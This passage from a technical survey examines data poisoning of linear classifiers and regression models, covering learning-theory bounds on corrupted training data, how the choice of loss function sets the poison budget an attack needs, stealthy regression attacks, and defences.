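At a 3% budget this takes u of only about 33, instead of 53. For means of −2 and +2 it takes about 67 instead of 96. The usual penalty on large weights does not affect the threshold, because its slope is zero at w = 0. Without a penalty, the new weight is −1/u, or about −0.03, but its sign alone decides the predictions, and the error is again 84.1%. The fixed-weight model therefore understates how vulnerable an ordinary SVM would be on the same data. (This calculation, too, is not in the paper, which leaves the general case to future work.)

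Free weights also help explain why real datasets do not show the all-or-nothing pattern. In the attack experiments, a 3% budget raised the error by about 2 to 33 points, and the model with fixed weights does not easily explain an intermediate increase such as 8 points. Costa and colleagues' logistic-regression experiments show both gradual and sudden damage. On Banknote, a counterfeit-detection dataset, the accuracy drop grew from 13 points at a 5% budget to 29 at the highest budgets, while on Spambase most of the drop had already happened at 5%. At budgets of 10% and above, the Matthews correlation on Spambase was close to zero. The poison had therefore made the classifier uninformative but had not reversed it, since a reversed classifier would have a clearly negative correlation.

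### More dimensions

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, drops the restrictions to one dimension and a fixed weight, but also the limit on where the poison may lie. He proves that a single poison point can then make linear or logistic regression learn any parameters the attacker wants. The attacker sums the gradients of the clean examples at those parameters and adds one point whose gradient cancels the sum. Because the loss is convex, those parameters then minimize it. In the one-dimensional model, this corresponds to letting u grow without limit, where any budget flips the sign. Hoang notes that the construction doesn't work when the feasible set is bounded.

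Hoang's main theorem is about learners that limit how much each example's gradient can influence training. With H honest examples, P poison points and at least 169·H²/P² parameters, the attacker can still make any chosen model a resting point of training. This is because, in many dimensions, the gradients of honest examples point in almost unrelated directions and largely cancel, while the attacker can make all the poison gradients point the same way. He suggests, without a full proof, that the result would still hold if feature values were limited.

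The theorem assumes features whose distribution looks the same in every direction, with no separate classes, so it does not show how separation protects a dataset. Its constants also put it far from the experiments on benchmark datasets. At a 3% budget, it requires about 188,000 parameters and, as stated, some 14 billion honest examples.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) extends the two bell curves to many dimensions, with equally likely classes, a shared covariance and trained weights. But its attacker plants a backdoor by adding a fixed trigger to the features of some negative examples and relabeling them as positive. The theory describes how the learner responds to this kind of poison and does not identify which poison would cause the most errors overall. Nobody appears to have derived the optimal indiscriminate attack for trained weights, many dimensions and a bounded feasible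 set.

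## What learning theory proves about margins and corrupted data

The solution for two bell curves is exact, but it covers only one family of distributions. Since the 1980s, learning theorists have asked more generally what error a learner can guarantee when an adversary controls a fraction η of the training data. Their theorems hold for every attack, so a better attack cannot overturn them. But the theorems either describe the worst distribution in a large class, which may look nothing like real data, or rest on assumptions that real data may not meet.

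### A limit for every learner

Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise, the standard model of corrupted training data, in 1985. The learner draws training examples one at a time. Each example is clean with probability 1 − η, and with probability η the adversary chooses its features and label without restriction. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the clean distribution, the correct classifier and the learner's internal state. This is the same as a poisoning attack that can add points anywhere, except that the number of bad examples is random.

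Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for almost any class of models, no learner can guarantee an error below t unless

η < t / (1 + t)

No learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). Since η = ε/(1 + ε), this limit equals the poisoning budget ε. In the worst case, an adversary who adds 3% poison can force a 3% error on any learner.

The proof sets up two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. Here is a simplified version with 1,000 clean examples. Of these, 970 lie at a point A and are positive, and 30 lie at a point B. In one world the true label at B is positive, and the adversary adds 30 copies of B with a negative label. In the other world the true label at B is negative, and the adversary adds 30 copies with a positive label. Both worlds produce the same training set: 970 positives at A, and 30 positives and 30 negatives at B. Whichever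 label the learner gives to B, it is wrong in one of the worlds on 3% of fresh examples. More data or more computing power would not help. (Kearns and Li use four points and treat positive and negative examples separately, but the idea is the same.)

Random mistakes do much less harm. If each label flips independently with a fixed probability below one half, most labels at B are still right, so with enough data the learner can go by the majority. Kearns and Li cite an earlier result by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who showed that efficient learners for some classes of models can tolerate any flip rate below one half.

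A stronger adversary can also remove examples. In the nasty noise model, which Mahloujifar et al. (2018) describe as closely related to Valiant's, the adversary sees the whole clean sample before choosing what to change. The limit doubles against this adversary. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 clean examples lie at B and the adversary replaces 30 of them (η = 3%) with copies that have the opposite label. The learner again can't tell the two worlds apart, but a wrong guess at B now produces an error of 6%, or 2η.

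Mahloujifar et al. also point out that Kearns and Li's proof relies on a carefully chosen distribution. The distribution must include a region that is just rare enough for the adversary to match its examples one for one, and whose label cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. A real dataset may have no such region, so the limit does not predict how vulnerable that dataset is.

The limit also doesn't explain the worst results on real data. A 3% budget raised the error on Enron by about 32 points, more than ten times what the theorem makes unavoidable. If a learner picks the linear classifier with the fewest training mistakes, that classifier makes no more mistakes in total than the clean classifier, which makes its usual mistakes plus at most εn on the poison. The chosen classifier's error on the clean training examples is therefore at most 3 points higher than the clean classifier's.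 But finding this classifier can be extremely hard. Talwar (2020) notes in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* that, in the worst case, even getting within a large factor of the smallest number of mistakes is computationally intractable. Practical learners minimise a convex surrogate loss instead, which makes them more vulnerable to corrupted data.

### What a convex loss costs without a margin

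The theorems below assume that every point, clean or poisoned, lies within distance 1 of the origin, and that some linear classifier through the origin puts every clean point on the correct side, at least γ from the boundary. So γ is the margin relative to the radius within which the attacker can place points. If the attacker can place points twice as far out, rescaling the data to fit within distance 1 halves γ.

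Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, proved that learners that minimise a convex surrogate can fail to reach error t when the corrupted fraction is 16tγ, where γ is the margin. A halfspace is the region on one side of a linear boundary, and theorists often use the word for the classifier itself. The proof needs data with only two features.

A clean dataset has 1,000 positive examples, 290 at (0.1, 0) and 710 at (0, 1). (Moving half of them to the mirror-image positions with negative labels would change nothing.) The weights w = (10, 1) give every example a signed score of exactly 1, so the hinge loss is zero and the margin is about 0.1. An attacker then adds 30 negative examples at (1, 0). The original weights have a loss of 11 on each of these, or 330 in total. The weights (−1, 1) have no loss on the poison and a loss of 1.1 on each of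 the 290 clean examples at (0.1, 0), or 319 in total. This is the minimum total loss, so the learner switches to these weights, and the error on the clean data rises from 0 to 29%.

Under hinge loss, each example with a signed score below 1 pulls on the weights in proportion to its distance from the origin. A poison point at distance 1 therefore pulls as hard as 1/γ clean points at distance γ, or ten clean points at distance 0.1. Here the 290 clean points pull with a total force of 29 and the 30 poison points with a total force of 30. The same balance determines when the sign flips in the bell-curve model with trained weights.

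As the margin shrinks, the number of clean examples that one poison point can outweigh grows without limit. If 900 of the 1,000 clean examples lay at (0.001, 0), their combined pull would be 0.9, and a single poison point at (1, 0) would outweigh them all. One bad example in a thousand would then cause an error of 90%. As in the bell-curve model, the usual penalties on large weights would not prevent the flip, and Long and Servedio's theorem covers such penalties.

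For convex losses, a limit of this order is nearly tight. In *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) found that minimizing a surrogate loss guarantees an error of at most order ν/γ, where ν is the best linear classifier's error rate when points inside the margin also count as errors. Talwar credits them with showing that the hinge loss is close to the best possible in this worst case. With γ = 0.1 and 3% of the data corrupted, the error may therefore reach 30%, up to a constant factor.

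Long and Servedio also designed a learner that does not minimise a convex loss. It draws random linear classifiers without looking at the data, so the poison can't influence them, and uses the data only to select and combine the useful ones. The combining method limits how much weight any single example can gain. The learner tolerates a corrupted fraction of order tγ√log(1/γ). Leaving constants aside, this improves on tγ by a factor of only about two at γ = 0.01, so abandoning convexity in this way gains little.

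All these failures involve mislabelled points far from the boundary. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, showed that hinge loss minimisation can also fail under milder conditions. In their setting, clean points are spread evenly over a ball, and the adversary can only choose, for each location, a probability below one half that the label flips. Minimising the hinge loss can then produce a classifier whose error stays above the best achievable, however much data is used. The theorem shows only that some excess error remains, which is a much smaller failure than the collapse in the example above. Awasthi and colleagues avoid it by minimising the hinge loss repeatedly in ever narrower bands around the current boundary, where no example is far enough away to dominate. Their guarantee requires flip probabilities below about two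 in a million.

### When hinge loss minimisation is safe

The example with 290 points near the boundary shows that a margin alone does not protect a dataset against a budget of 3%. SVMs and logistic regression often perform well despite bad data in practice, so Talwar looked for further conditions that would provide protection. His result combines the margin with a condition on the clean data and a measure of how much harm the corrupted data can do.

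The condition on the clean data concerns how isolated its points are. Take any direction w of length 1 and any clean example (z, y). The "pancake" around that example is the set of examples whose signed distance along w is close to its own:

|y′(w·x) − y(w·z)| ≤ τ

Geometrically, the pancake is a slab of thickness 2τ perpendicular to w, after each negative example has been reflected through the origin. It is ρ-dense if it contains at least a fraction ρ of the clean data. The data satisfies the dense pancakes condition if, for every direction w, all but a fraction β of clean points have ρ-dense pancakes. In other words, whichever direction the reflected data is projected onto, nearly every point lands close to many others.

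The measure of harm is the sum norm of the corrupted set O. It is the largest combined pull that any selection of corrupted examples can exert:

S(O) = the greatest length of Σ yᵢxᵢ over all subsets of O

Suppose the training set has n examples, of which ηn are corrupted, and the learner minimises the hinge loss over weights no longer than 1/γ. Talwar's theorem states that if τ ≤ γ/2 and

(1 − η) · ρ · √(γ² − τ²) · n > S(O)

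then the trained classifier's error on clean data is at most β. The logistic loss also qualifies if it is cut off so that it stays flat for signed scores above 1.

The proof works by contradiction from the first-order optimality condition, meaning that at the learner's solution the pulls of all the examples must balance.

1. Suppose the trained weights w misclassify a clean point z that has a dense pancake. Its signed distance to the boundary is then zero or negative.
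2. Every clean point in its pancake has a signed distance of at most τ, which is at most γ/2. Since w is no longer than 1/γ, these points have signed scores of at most ½, so the hinge loss is still pulling on all of them.
3. Because of the margin, each of these points pulls towards the correct classifier with a force of at least γ. There are at least ρ(1 − η)n of them, so together they pull with at least γρ(1 − η)n. No other clean point pulls the opposite way.
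4. The corrupted examples can pull back with a force of at most S(O). If that is smaller, the pulls don't balance and w can't be the solution.

If w has reached its maximum length, the pulls need to balance only in directions perpendicular to w. The proof then uses the part of the correct direction perpendicular to w, and the force per point falls from γ to √(γ² − τ²). The argument still holds for the remaining clean points, because any that would pull the wrong way in this direction have signed scores above 1 and so do not pull.

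The argument holds even when the loss is large. The trained classifier can have a huge loss on the poisoned points and a considerable loss on clean points, yet still label the clean points correctly.

If the corrupted examples may lie anywhere within distance 1, their sum norm can be as large as ηn, which happens when they all pull in the same direction. With τ = γ/2, and dividing by the number of clean examples, the condition becomes

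ε < 0.87 · ρ · γ

For the theorem to cover a budget of 3%, the product ργ must therefore be at least about 0.035. The earlier example falls just short. Its 290 vulnerable points sit in one place, so their pancakes contain at least 29% of the data in every direction, and the margin is 0.0995. The theorem protects the classifier against up to 24 poison points, and the attack above succeeds with 30, so the guarantee is close to the actual limit in this example.

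The guaranteed error β can be far below η/(1 − η) without contradicting Kearns and Li, because their construction doesn't meet the theorem's density requirement. Only 3% of the clean data lies at B, so ρ is 0.03, and since γ can't exceed 1, the theorem protects that region only against budgets below 2.6%. A region can be safe only if it contains enough clean points that the attacker can't outweigh them.

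Talwar also allows for data that a linear classifier cannot separate perfectly. If a share α of the clean points violates the margin, counting them as corrupted raises η by α and adds α to the guaranteed error.

### Added points and flipped labels

An adversary who can flip labels but can't move the points is more limited, because the corrupted examples keep the positions of genuine data. In high dimensions, genuine points lie in widely scattered directions, so the corrupted examples can't all push the classifier the same way.

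Talwar makes this precise for mixtures of a few log-concave distributions, a family that includes normal, exponential and uniform distributions and excludes heavy tails. Each point has a length of about 1 spread over d dimensions, so it extends only about 1/√d along any single direction. If an adversary flips a large number m of labels, their combined pull is of order m/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of m. With 10,000 features, each flipped label pulls about a hundredth as hard as a freely placed poison point. So if the margin γ is at least a constant times 1/√d, and the centres of the clusters are not much further from the origin than γ, the hinge loss tolerates a constant fraction of flipped labels, which does not shrink with the margin.

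This requires only a small margin, a constant factor larger than 1/√d. Even randomly scattered points have a margin of about 1/√d for any classifier, apart from a small share that lie closer to the boundary, and Talwar calls such a margin "trivial". The condition on the centres matters because flipped points from one cluster have effects on the classifier that add up along the line from the origin to the cluster's centre.

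When an attacker can add arbitrary points, the learner's tolerance is of order γ instead of a constant. This fits the attack experiments, in which label flipping did much less damage than placing points.

Talwar's theorem needs at least on the order of d training examples. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) studies the opposite regime, where a model has so many features that it can fit every training example, including the wrong ones. It shows that, for separable data with a few important features and a great many nearly unrelated ones, the classifier with the largest margin on the noisy training set can still be close to optimal under some amount of label noise. This noise is part of the data distribution, so the result offers no protection against an attacker who chooses where to put points.

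### Tolerating a constant fraction of arbitrary points

Talwar's limit of order γ for arbitrary points comes from the attacker's freedom to line up all the poison. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, observed that lined-up points give themselves away, because they produce an unusually large variance in one direction. His algorithm exploits this in three steps:

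1. It discards points that lie too far from the origin.
2. It gives every remaining example a weight between 0 and 1, such that the weighted variance is small in every direction and the weights still add up to nearly the whole sample.
3. It minimises the hinge loss with these weights.

The weighting works because the sum norm of a set is at most the square root of its size times the sum of its squared projections onto the direction where that sum is largest. Capping the variance therefore caps the sum norm, lowering the bound from order η·n to order √(η/d)·n. Since the margin must be at least of order 1/√d, the factor of √d cancels, and the corrupted fraction that the learner tolerates no longer depends on the margin or the target error.

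That constant is 1/2³², or about one in four billion, so a dataset with fewer than four billion examples would contain, on average, less than one corrupted example. Shen says he made little effort to improve the constant and that his method could not bring it close to one half. The theorem establishes how the tolerance scales, but it doesn't protect any dataset of ordinary size against a 3% budget.

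Shen also proves a version in which the margin assumption applies to the cluster centres rather than to every point. If the centres lie far enough from the boundary, at a distance of order 1/√d times a logarithmic factor, the points scattered around them have a margin with high probability. This is closer to how class separation enters the bell-curve model.

Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, extended the method to problems in which only s of the d features matter. Their algorithm needs a number of examples that grows with s² and a power of log d, while Shen's original algorithm needs a number proportional to d. They prove a tolerance of 1/2²⁸ and say that more careful constants would raise it to 2⁻⁹/k², where k is the number of clusters. With two clusters, that would be about 0.05%, which is 60 times below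 the usual budget.

The table lists the main results in a common notation, with t for the target error.

| Source | Assumptions on the clean data | Learner | Corrupted fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | none | any | must be below t/(1 + t) |
| Long and Servedio | margin γ | convex surrogate | can fail at 16tγ |
| Long and Servedio | margin γ | boosting of random classifiers | tolerates order tγ√log(1/γ) |
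| Talwar | margin γ, pancakes of density ρ | hinge loss | tolerates order ργ |
| Talwar | margin of order 1/√d, log-concave clusters | hinge loss, labels flipped only | tolerates a constant |
| Shen | margin of order 1/√d, log-concave clusters | weighted hinge loss | tolerates 1/2³² |
| Zeng and Shen | as for Shen, with s relevant features | weighted hinge loss with a sparsity limit | tolerates 1/2²⁸ |

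### Checking the conditions on a real dataset

The margin is the easiest condition to check. If the classes are separable, an SVM with a negligible weight penalty finds the largest margin, and dividing it by the radius of the feasible set gives γ. In text datasets like Enron, word counts have no upper limit, so the radius is infinite, γ is zero and the theorems give no guarantee unless the defender filters the data. For MNIST, with 784 pixels between 0 and 1, the radius is 14 if the origin is a uniformly grey image. At a density of ρ = 0.5, a 3% budget would then require a margin of roughly 1 in pixel units.

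Most real datasets are not separable, though, and the points that violate the margin use up the tolerance for corruption. The SVM's base error is already above 3% on MNIST 4–9 and on Adult, so if points like those it misclassifies count as corrupted, they exceed the budget before the attacker adds any.

The pancake condition is harder to check because it has to hold in every direction. Talwar notes that the proof uses only the direction of the trained weights, so a defender could check the condition in that direction alone on a clean validation set. But a defender with clean labelled data could measure the model's error on it directly. The trained direction also depends on the poison, so a check after one attack would not show that the dataset can withstand another.

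Talwar proves that if a distribution has dense pancakes, a large enough sample from it will have them too, at half the density. For 784 features, a density of 0.5 and an allowance of 0.05 in the thickness, his formula requires about 47,000 examples. The MNIST training set has only about 13,000 ones and sevens.

The sum norm is easier to bound. For arbitrary points it is at most the number of poison points times the radius. For flipped labels, Shen's inequality bounds it using the largest variance in the data, which standard software can compute. Log-concavity is an idealisation that no finite sample can confirm, and word counts fit it badly because they are mostly zero with a few large values.

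Neither Talwar nor Shen reports measuring these quantities on a real dataset. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a dataset that fails them may still be hard to poison.

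## How the loss function sets the price of an attack

A poison point affects a model only through the gradient of the loss, so the choice of loss limits how much a single point can move the model. In their 2023 paper on model-targeted attacks, Lu and colleagues used this limit to derive the minimum amount of poisoned data needed to produce any given model.

### The budget a target model requires

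Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular weight vector w. As in the KKT attack, the slopes of the clean data and the poison must then cancel at w. If g is the average gradient of the clean data at w and p is the average gradient of the poison, the condition is

g + ε·p = 0

Lu and colleagues call w "poisoning reachable" if some permitted poison set satisfies this.

Every component of the two vectors has to cancel, but if the features have no limits, only one number matters. A poison point's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by a factor that depends only on its signed score under w. The attacker can slide the point parallel to the decision boundary, which leaves the score and the factor unchanged, and so supply any pull in those directions. Only the direction of w itself remains. Along w, under the logistic loss, a poison point with signed score t contributes

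−t / (1 + eᵗ)

This has a minimum of about −0.278 at t = 1.28. (The number 0.278 approximates Lambert's W function at 1/e, which is the number v that solves v·eᵛ = 1/e.) The loss is almost flat at much higher scores, and points with scores near zero lie too close to the boundary to contribute much along w.

If w·g is positive, the clean data pushes the weights back towards zero, and the poison has to offset that push. Since one point offsets at most 0.278, the budget must be at least

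τ = w·g / 0.278

Some poison set can produce w if and only if the poisoning budget is at least τ. If w·g is negative, τ is zero, so any budget is enough.

In a small example (not from the paper), the clean set has 1,000 examples, with positives at x = 1 and negatives at x = −1, and the classifier has one weight, w, and no intercept. Any w > 0 classifies every example correctly. The attacker wants w = −1, which misclassifies every example with a signed score of −1. For each clean example, w·g is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731, so τ is 0.731/0.278, or about 263%. The attacker therefore needs 2,625 poison points, which could all be negatives at x = 1.28.

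### Comparing loss functions

The same calculation works for other losses. The table gives the results for this example, with the target w = −1 and the much shorter target w = −0.01. The "largest offset" is the most that one poison point can contribute to counteracting the clean data's push.

| Loss | Penalty | Largest offset | Signed score where it occurs | τ for w = −1 | τ for w = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
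| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.0% |
| Logistic | log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | 0.278 | 1.28 | 263% | 1.8% |
| Exponential | e⁻ᵗ | 0.368 | 1 | 739% | 2.7% |
| Squared, labels ±1 | ½(1 − t)² | 0.25 | 0.5 | 800% | 4.0% |
| Squared, any target value y | ½(w·x − y)² | unlimited | – | 0 | 0 |
| Unhinged, with a weight penalty | 1 − t | unlimited | – | 0 | 0 |

The amount of poison an attack needs depends on the gradient of the clean data as well as on how much each poison point can offset. A poison point can offset more under the exponential loss than under the logistic loss, but a badly misclassified clean example also has a much larger gradient, so the exponential loss requires nearly three times as much poison to reach w = −1.

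The two rows for the squared loss differ only in which labels the attacker may use. In least-squares regression, the gradient of a point is (w·x − y)·x. If y can be any number, the attacker can make this gradient as large as necessary, so one point far from the regression line can outweigh any amount of clean data. Lu and colleagues conclude that least squares has no threshold, but this assumes unlimited y. If labels must be ±1, a point can offset at most 0.25, and there is a threshold.

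A loss can also make τ infinite. Lu and colleagues construct one that is exactly zero for every correctly classified point. Poison points that w classifies correctly then have no gradient, so no poison can make training settle at w if w misclassifies any clean example. But this loss is also zero when all the weights are zero, so training may return a useless model even without an attacker. Any loss that slopes downwards at a score of zero, as the usual ones do, gives correctly classified poison points some gradient and therefore makes τ finite.

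### A threshold for a model, not for a dataset

τ depends on the target, so a high value for one bad model does not show that a dataset is hard to poison. Lu and colleagues give an example with three clean points, positives at (1, 1) and (−1, 1) and a negative at (0, 1), where the constant second coordinate provides the intercept. Logistic regression learns the weights (0, log 2) and labels everything positive. Doubling or halving these weights changes no prediction, but the required budget τ is about 66% for the doubled weights and zero for the halved ones.

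The same thing happens to harmful models. In the one-weight example, w = −1, w = −0.1 and w = −0.01 all misclassify every example, but under the logistic loss their thresholds are 263%, 19% and 1.8%. The clean push w·g shrinks as w approaches zero because w is one of its factors, while the largest offset stays at 0.278 because it depends only on the poison point's score. So for any direction of the weights, however harmful, a short enough vector has a threshold τ below 3%. A penalty on large weights doesn't prevent this, because its contribution to w·g falls with the square of the vector's length.

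The threshold also qualifies Hoang's result that a single unbounded poison point can produce any parameters. For logistic regression with two labels, one such point can produce weights in any direction, but it cannot produce weights with a large norm if the gradient on a large clean dataset opposes them.

As the target w shrinks toward zero, the poison points must lie farther from the origin. At the minimum budget, each point must have a signed score of 1.28, which puts it 1.28 from the origin when w = −1, 12.8 when w = −0.1, and 128 when w = −0.01.

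An attacker with more than the minimum budget can place the poison points closer to the origin, but only up to a limit. At w = 0, the slope of the logistic loss differs between examples only through their features, so the sign of w reverses only if εu exceeds 1, where u is the poison's distance from the origin. This is the same condition as for the hinge loss with a free weight in the example with two bell curves. At a 3% budget, the poison must lie more than 33 units from the origin, while the clean data lies at 1. If the feasible set ends at 10, no 3% attack can reverse this classifier, even though τ falls to zero for very short reversed weights.

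The condition also holds for the exponential loss, the squared loss with labels ±1 and the unhinged loss, because each gives all examples the same slope factor at w = 0. In one dimension without an intercept, the loss therefore affects only how large the reversed weight can be, and the room for poison determines whether the sign reverses. With more features, the choice of loss can also change the boundary. In the experiments of Suya and colleagues, however, differences between datasets mattered much more than the choice between hinge and logistic loss.

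Fixing even one coordinate can raise the threshold τ above zero. In the three-example dataset, τ is zero for the halved weights only if the attacker can change the constant coordinate. With a real intercept, that coordinate must stay at 1, and the attacker needs a budget of about 14%.

### Testing the threshold with Gradient Canceling

To test the theory, Lu and colleagues built an attack called Gradient Canceling, a refinement of the KKT attack that works with any differentiable loss. It starts from randomly chosen clean examples, keeps their labels, and adjusts their features by gradient descent to make g + ε·p as short as possible. It can return points to the permitted range after each step, and it never retrains the victim during the attack. They made most of the targets by directly overwriting the parameters of a trained model. After each attack, they retrained the model from scratch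 on the clean and poisoned data together.

The threshold τ predicted the results well for logistic regression with two classes. On a synthetic dataset of 200 points scattered around the four inputs of the logical OR function, the attack used targets that misclassify every point. It cut accuracy from 100% to 0 only once the budget reached τ. The pattern was similar on 1,000 synthetic examples with ten features and on MNIST ones and sevens. The predictions became less accurate as the number of features grew, which the paper attributes mainly to the difficulty of the attacker's optimisation.

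With more than two classes, the formula no longer gives a proven minimum budget. For ten classes, the constant 0.278 rises to about 1.10, which makes the true lower bound about four times smaller, and even a budget that meets this bound may not be enough to produce the target. Lu and colleagues used the two-class formula anyway because it tracked their results better. In one of their own checks, it overstated the budget needed, giving 233% for a logistic-regression model that an earlier attack had produced with 100%.

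The next table compares the accuracy drop after retraining with the drop from writing the target parameters directly into the model. The percentages are the ratios of the two drops.

| Dataset and model | τ (two-class formula) | Share of target's drop at 3% budget | At 10% | At 100% | At a budget of τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 115% | 32% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 248% | 30% | 49% | 60% | 95% |
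| MNIST, convolutional network | 98% | 39% | 81% | 96% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), ResNet-18 | 129% | 63% | 76% | 85% | 92% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), ResNet-34 | 108% | 53% | 65% | 81% | 92% |

An attack with a budget of τ does nearly all of the target's damage, but much smaller budgets also do a lot. On logistic regression, a 10% budget, which is less than a tenth of τ, produces 90% of the accuracy drop. The attacker only needs the model to make mistakes, and many other weight vectors make nearly the same mistakes as the target but take less poisoned data to reach. So τ is a fair guide to whether training will reach particular parameters, but it doesn't predict well how much accuracy the victim will lose.

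Targets with smaller weights also required less poisoned data in the experiments. When Lu and colleagues halved the target weights for logistic regression on MNIST, τ fell from 115% to 54%, and the accuracy drop at a 3% budget rose from 23 to 44 points. At a 100% budget, the drop was 79.6 points, more than the 70.9 that the target itself causes, so retraining must have ended at a different model.

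These attacks allow pixel values outside the normal range. Confining the poison to the range of the clean data cut the drop for logistic regression from 22.8 to 11.3 points at a 3% budget, and from 63.8 to 26.8 at 10%. Raising the budget from 10% to 100% added only 2.2 points to the confined attack, so by then the limit on pixel values was restricting the damage much more than the number of poison points. The 11.3-point drop is still about four times the 2.8 points that the group's earlier attack achieved at the same budget, so earlier attacks on MNIST had failed partly because they were weak.

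Lu and colleagues also tried replacing clean examples with poisoned ones instead of adding poisoned ones to the clean data. At a 3% budget, this increased the drop only from 22.97 to 23.10 points. However, they chose which clean examples to remove at random, whereas a careful attacker would remove the most useful ones.

### Losses that tolerate random label noise

If convex losses give poison points so much pull, a natural remedy is a loss that copes better with bad labels. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, call a loss noise-tolerant if training on randomly flipped labels yields a classifier with the same clean error as training on correct labels. Counting mistakes, the 0–1 loss, has this property. If each label flips with probability q below one half, a classifier with true error R appears to have error

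q + (1 − 2q)·R

The ranking of classifiers by error therefore stays the same. If the flip probability varies across inputs but stays below one half, the property still holds as long as some available classifier makes no mistakes on the clean data. However, minimising this loss is computationally hard.

Manwani and Sastry prove that the squared loss tolerates uniform label flips when the classifier is linear. Flipping every label with the same probability q < 1/2 multiplies all the weights by 1 − 2q, which leaves every predicted sign unchanged. This tolerance can fail when the flip rate varies with location, which they show with an example of 36 points on a circle. They conclude that other losses they study, including the hinge and exponential losses, do not tolerate even uniform flips.

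In 2015, van Rooyen and colleagues proposed the unhinged loss, 1 − t, which is the hinge loss without the flat part. When labels are flipped at random with probability q, its average is 1 − (1 − 2q)·t, so the best weights of a given length do not change. Those weights are the average of y·x over the training set, rescaled to that length.

Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, showed that this tolerance can be useless. Their example has 1,000 clean points, all labeled positive: 250 at (1, 0), 250 at about (0.05, 0.999) and 500 at (0.05, −0.1). The weights (1, 0) classify all of them correctly, with a margin of 0.05. The unhinged loss produces weights in the direction of the average, (0.2875, 0.1997). The third group then gets a score of 0.05 × 0.2875 − 0.1 × 0.1997, or about −0.006, so the classifier gets half of the data wrong even though no labels were flipped and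 no points were added. The loss is noise-tolerant here only in the sense that noise does not raise the error above 50%.

Long and Servedio add that the unhinged loss gives reasonable accuracy on natural data, so the example shows a weakness in its guarantees more than in its typical performance. But the loss offers little protection against an attacker who chooses where to put points. Unlike under the hinge loss, a poison point keeps contributing to the gradient however high its signed score. Poison at distance u can shift the average of y·x by εu, so without a limit on u the attacker can turn the weights in any direction.

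### Regression as a task

Regression models predict a number, such as a house price, and usually minimise the squared loss. The usual measure of damage is the mean squared error on clean test data. This error has no upper limit, so the convention of comparing the error increase with the poisoning budget has no direct equivalent for regression.

The amount of poison an attack needs here depends on the permitted range of the target value y. Suppose 1,000 clean examples lie at x = 1, y = 1, and the attacker wants to change the weight from 1 to −1. If y is unlimited, a single poison point at x = 1, y = −2,001 is enough. If y must lie between −B and B, one point can offset a gradient of at most B²/4, so the attack needs a budget of at least 8/B². That is 800% for B = 1, 8% for B = 10 and 0.08% for B = 100. A bounded quantity such as a percentage is therefore much safer than one where the database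 accepts any number. Lu and colleagues tested the unlimited case with Gradient Canceling on synthetic data with two features. The attack reached its target at every budget, but with smaller budgets the poison points lay further from the clean data.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, first systematically studied the poisoning of linear regression, using data about health care, loans and real estate. One of their attacks needs little knowledge of the victim. It draws points that resemble the clean data, rounds their features to the ends of the permitted ranges, and sets each point's y to the extreme farther from the model's prediction. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) strengthened their optimisation-based attack by also spreading out the training data. This raised error further on all four datasets tested, under ordinary least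 squares and under three methods that penalise large weights.

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, covered far more tasks. Their attack uses a substitute dataset instead of the victim's and changes only the target values, pushing each to one of two limits. These extreme values are effective but easy to spot. The paper reports that its defence mitigates this and earlier attacks across 26 datasets.

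Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied attackers who avoid such extremes. They tested attacks on data about loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances, with poison making up as much as 45% of the training data. A setting α controls the trade-off, from maximum damage at α = 1 to maximum stealth near 0. They measured detectability by comparing the poison with two copies of the clean regression line, one shifted up and the other down by the typical size of the clean prediction errors.

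Without a defence, the most aggressive attacks did the most damage on all four datasets, but a defence could change the ranking. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues first tested three existing defences: one that keeps the points with the smallest errors, one that removes points with unusual gradients, and the Huber loss, which grows more slowly than the squared loss for large errors. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of these made the model worse than no defence, partly because they set the defences that discard a preset share of the data to remove 40% of it, whatever the true amount of poison. They then tested two more existing defences and one of their own, BayesClean, which rejects points that lie too far from a Bayesian regression's predictions, relative to the model's uncertainty. BayesClean outperformed most of the others once the poison exceeded roughly 20 to 30% of the data, even against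 stealthy attacks.

A stealthy attacker has to corrupt a much larger fraction of the data to do the same damage. If the poison has the same features as the clean data but sits exactly on the upper shifted line, least squares moves the fitted line up by the corrupted fraction η times the shift. The mean squared error then grows by a factor of 1 + η², an increase of 0.1% at η = 3% and 20% at η = 45%. An attacker who concentrates the points at extreme feature values can raise the error more. The shift is also wider on noisier data, so the attacker can place points farther from the clean line without making them stand out. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues likewise find that noise and uncertain predictions are central to the success of stealthy attacks.

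## Upper bounds on damage computed from clean data

The threshold τ is the amount of poison needed to reach one particular target model, but a defender needs an upper bound on the damage from any permitted poison set, whatever its target. Steinhardt and colleagues showed how to compute such a bound for linear classifiers from the clean data and the feasible set.

### From the attacker's problem to U(θ)

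The attacker wants the highest possible test error after retraining, which nobody can compute exactly. Steinhardt and colleagues replace it in four steps with a quantity that is easier to compute and, apart from one approximation in step 2, at least as large:

1. Replace the test error with the average hinge loss on fresh data, which is never smaller.
2. Replace the loss on fresh data with the average loss on the clean training set. The two are close if the model does not overfit.
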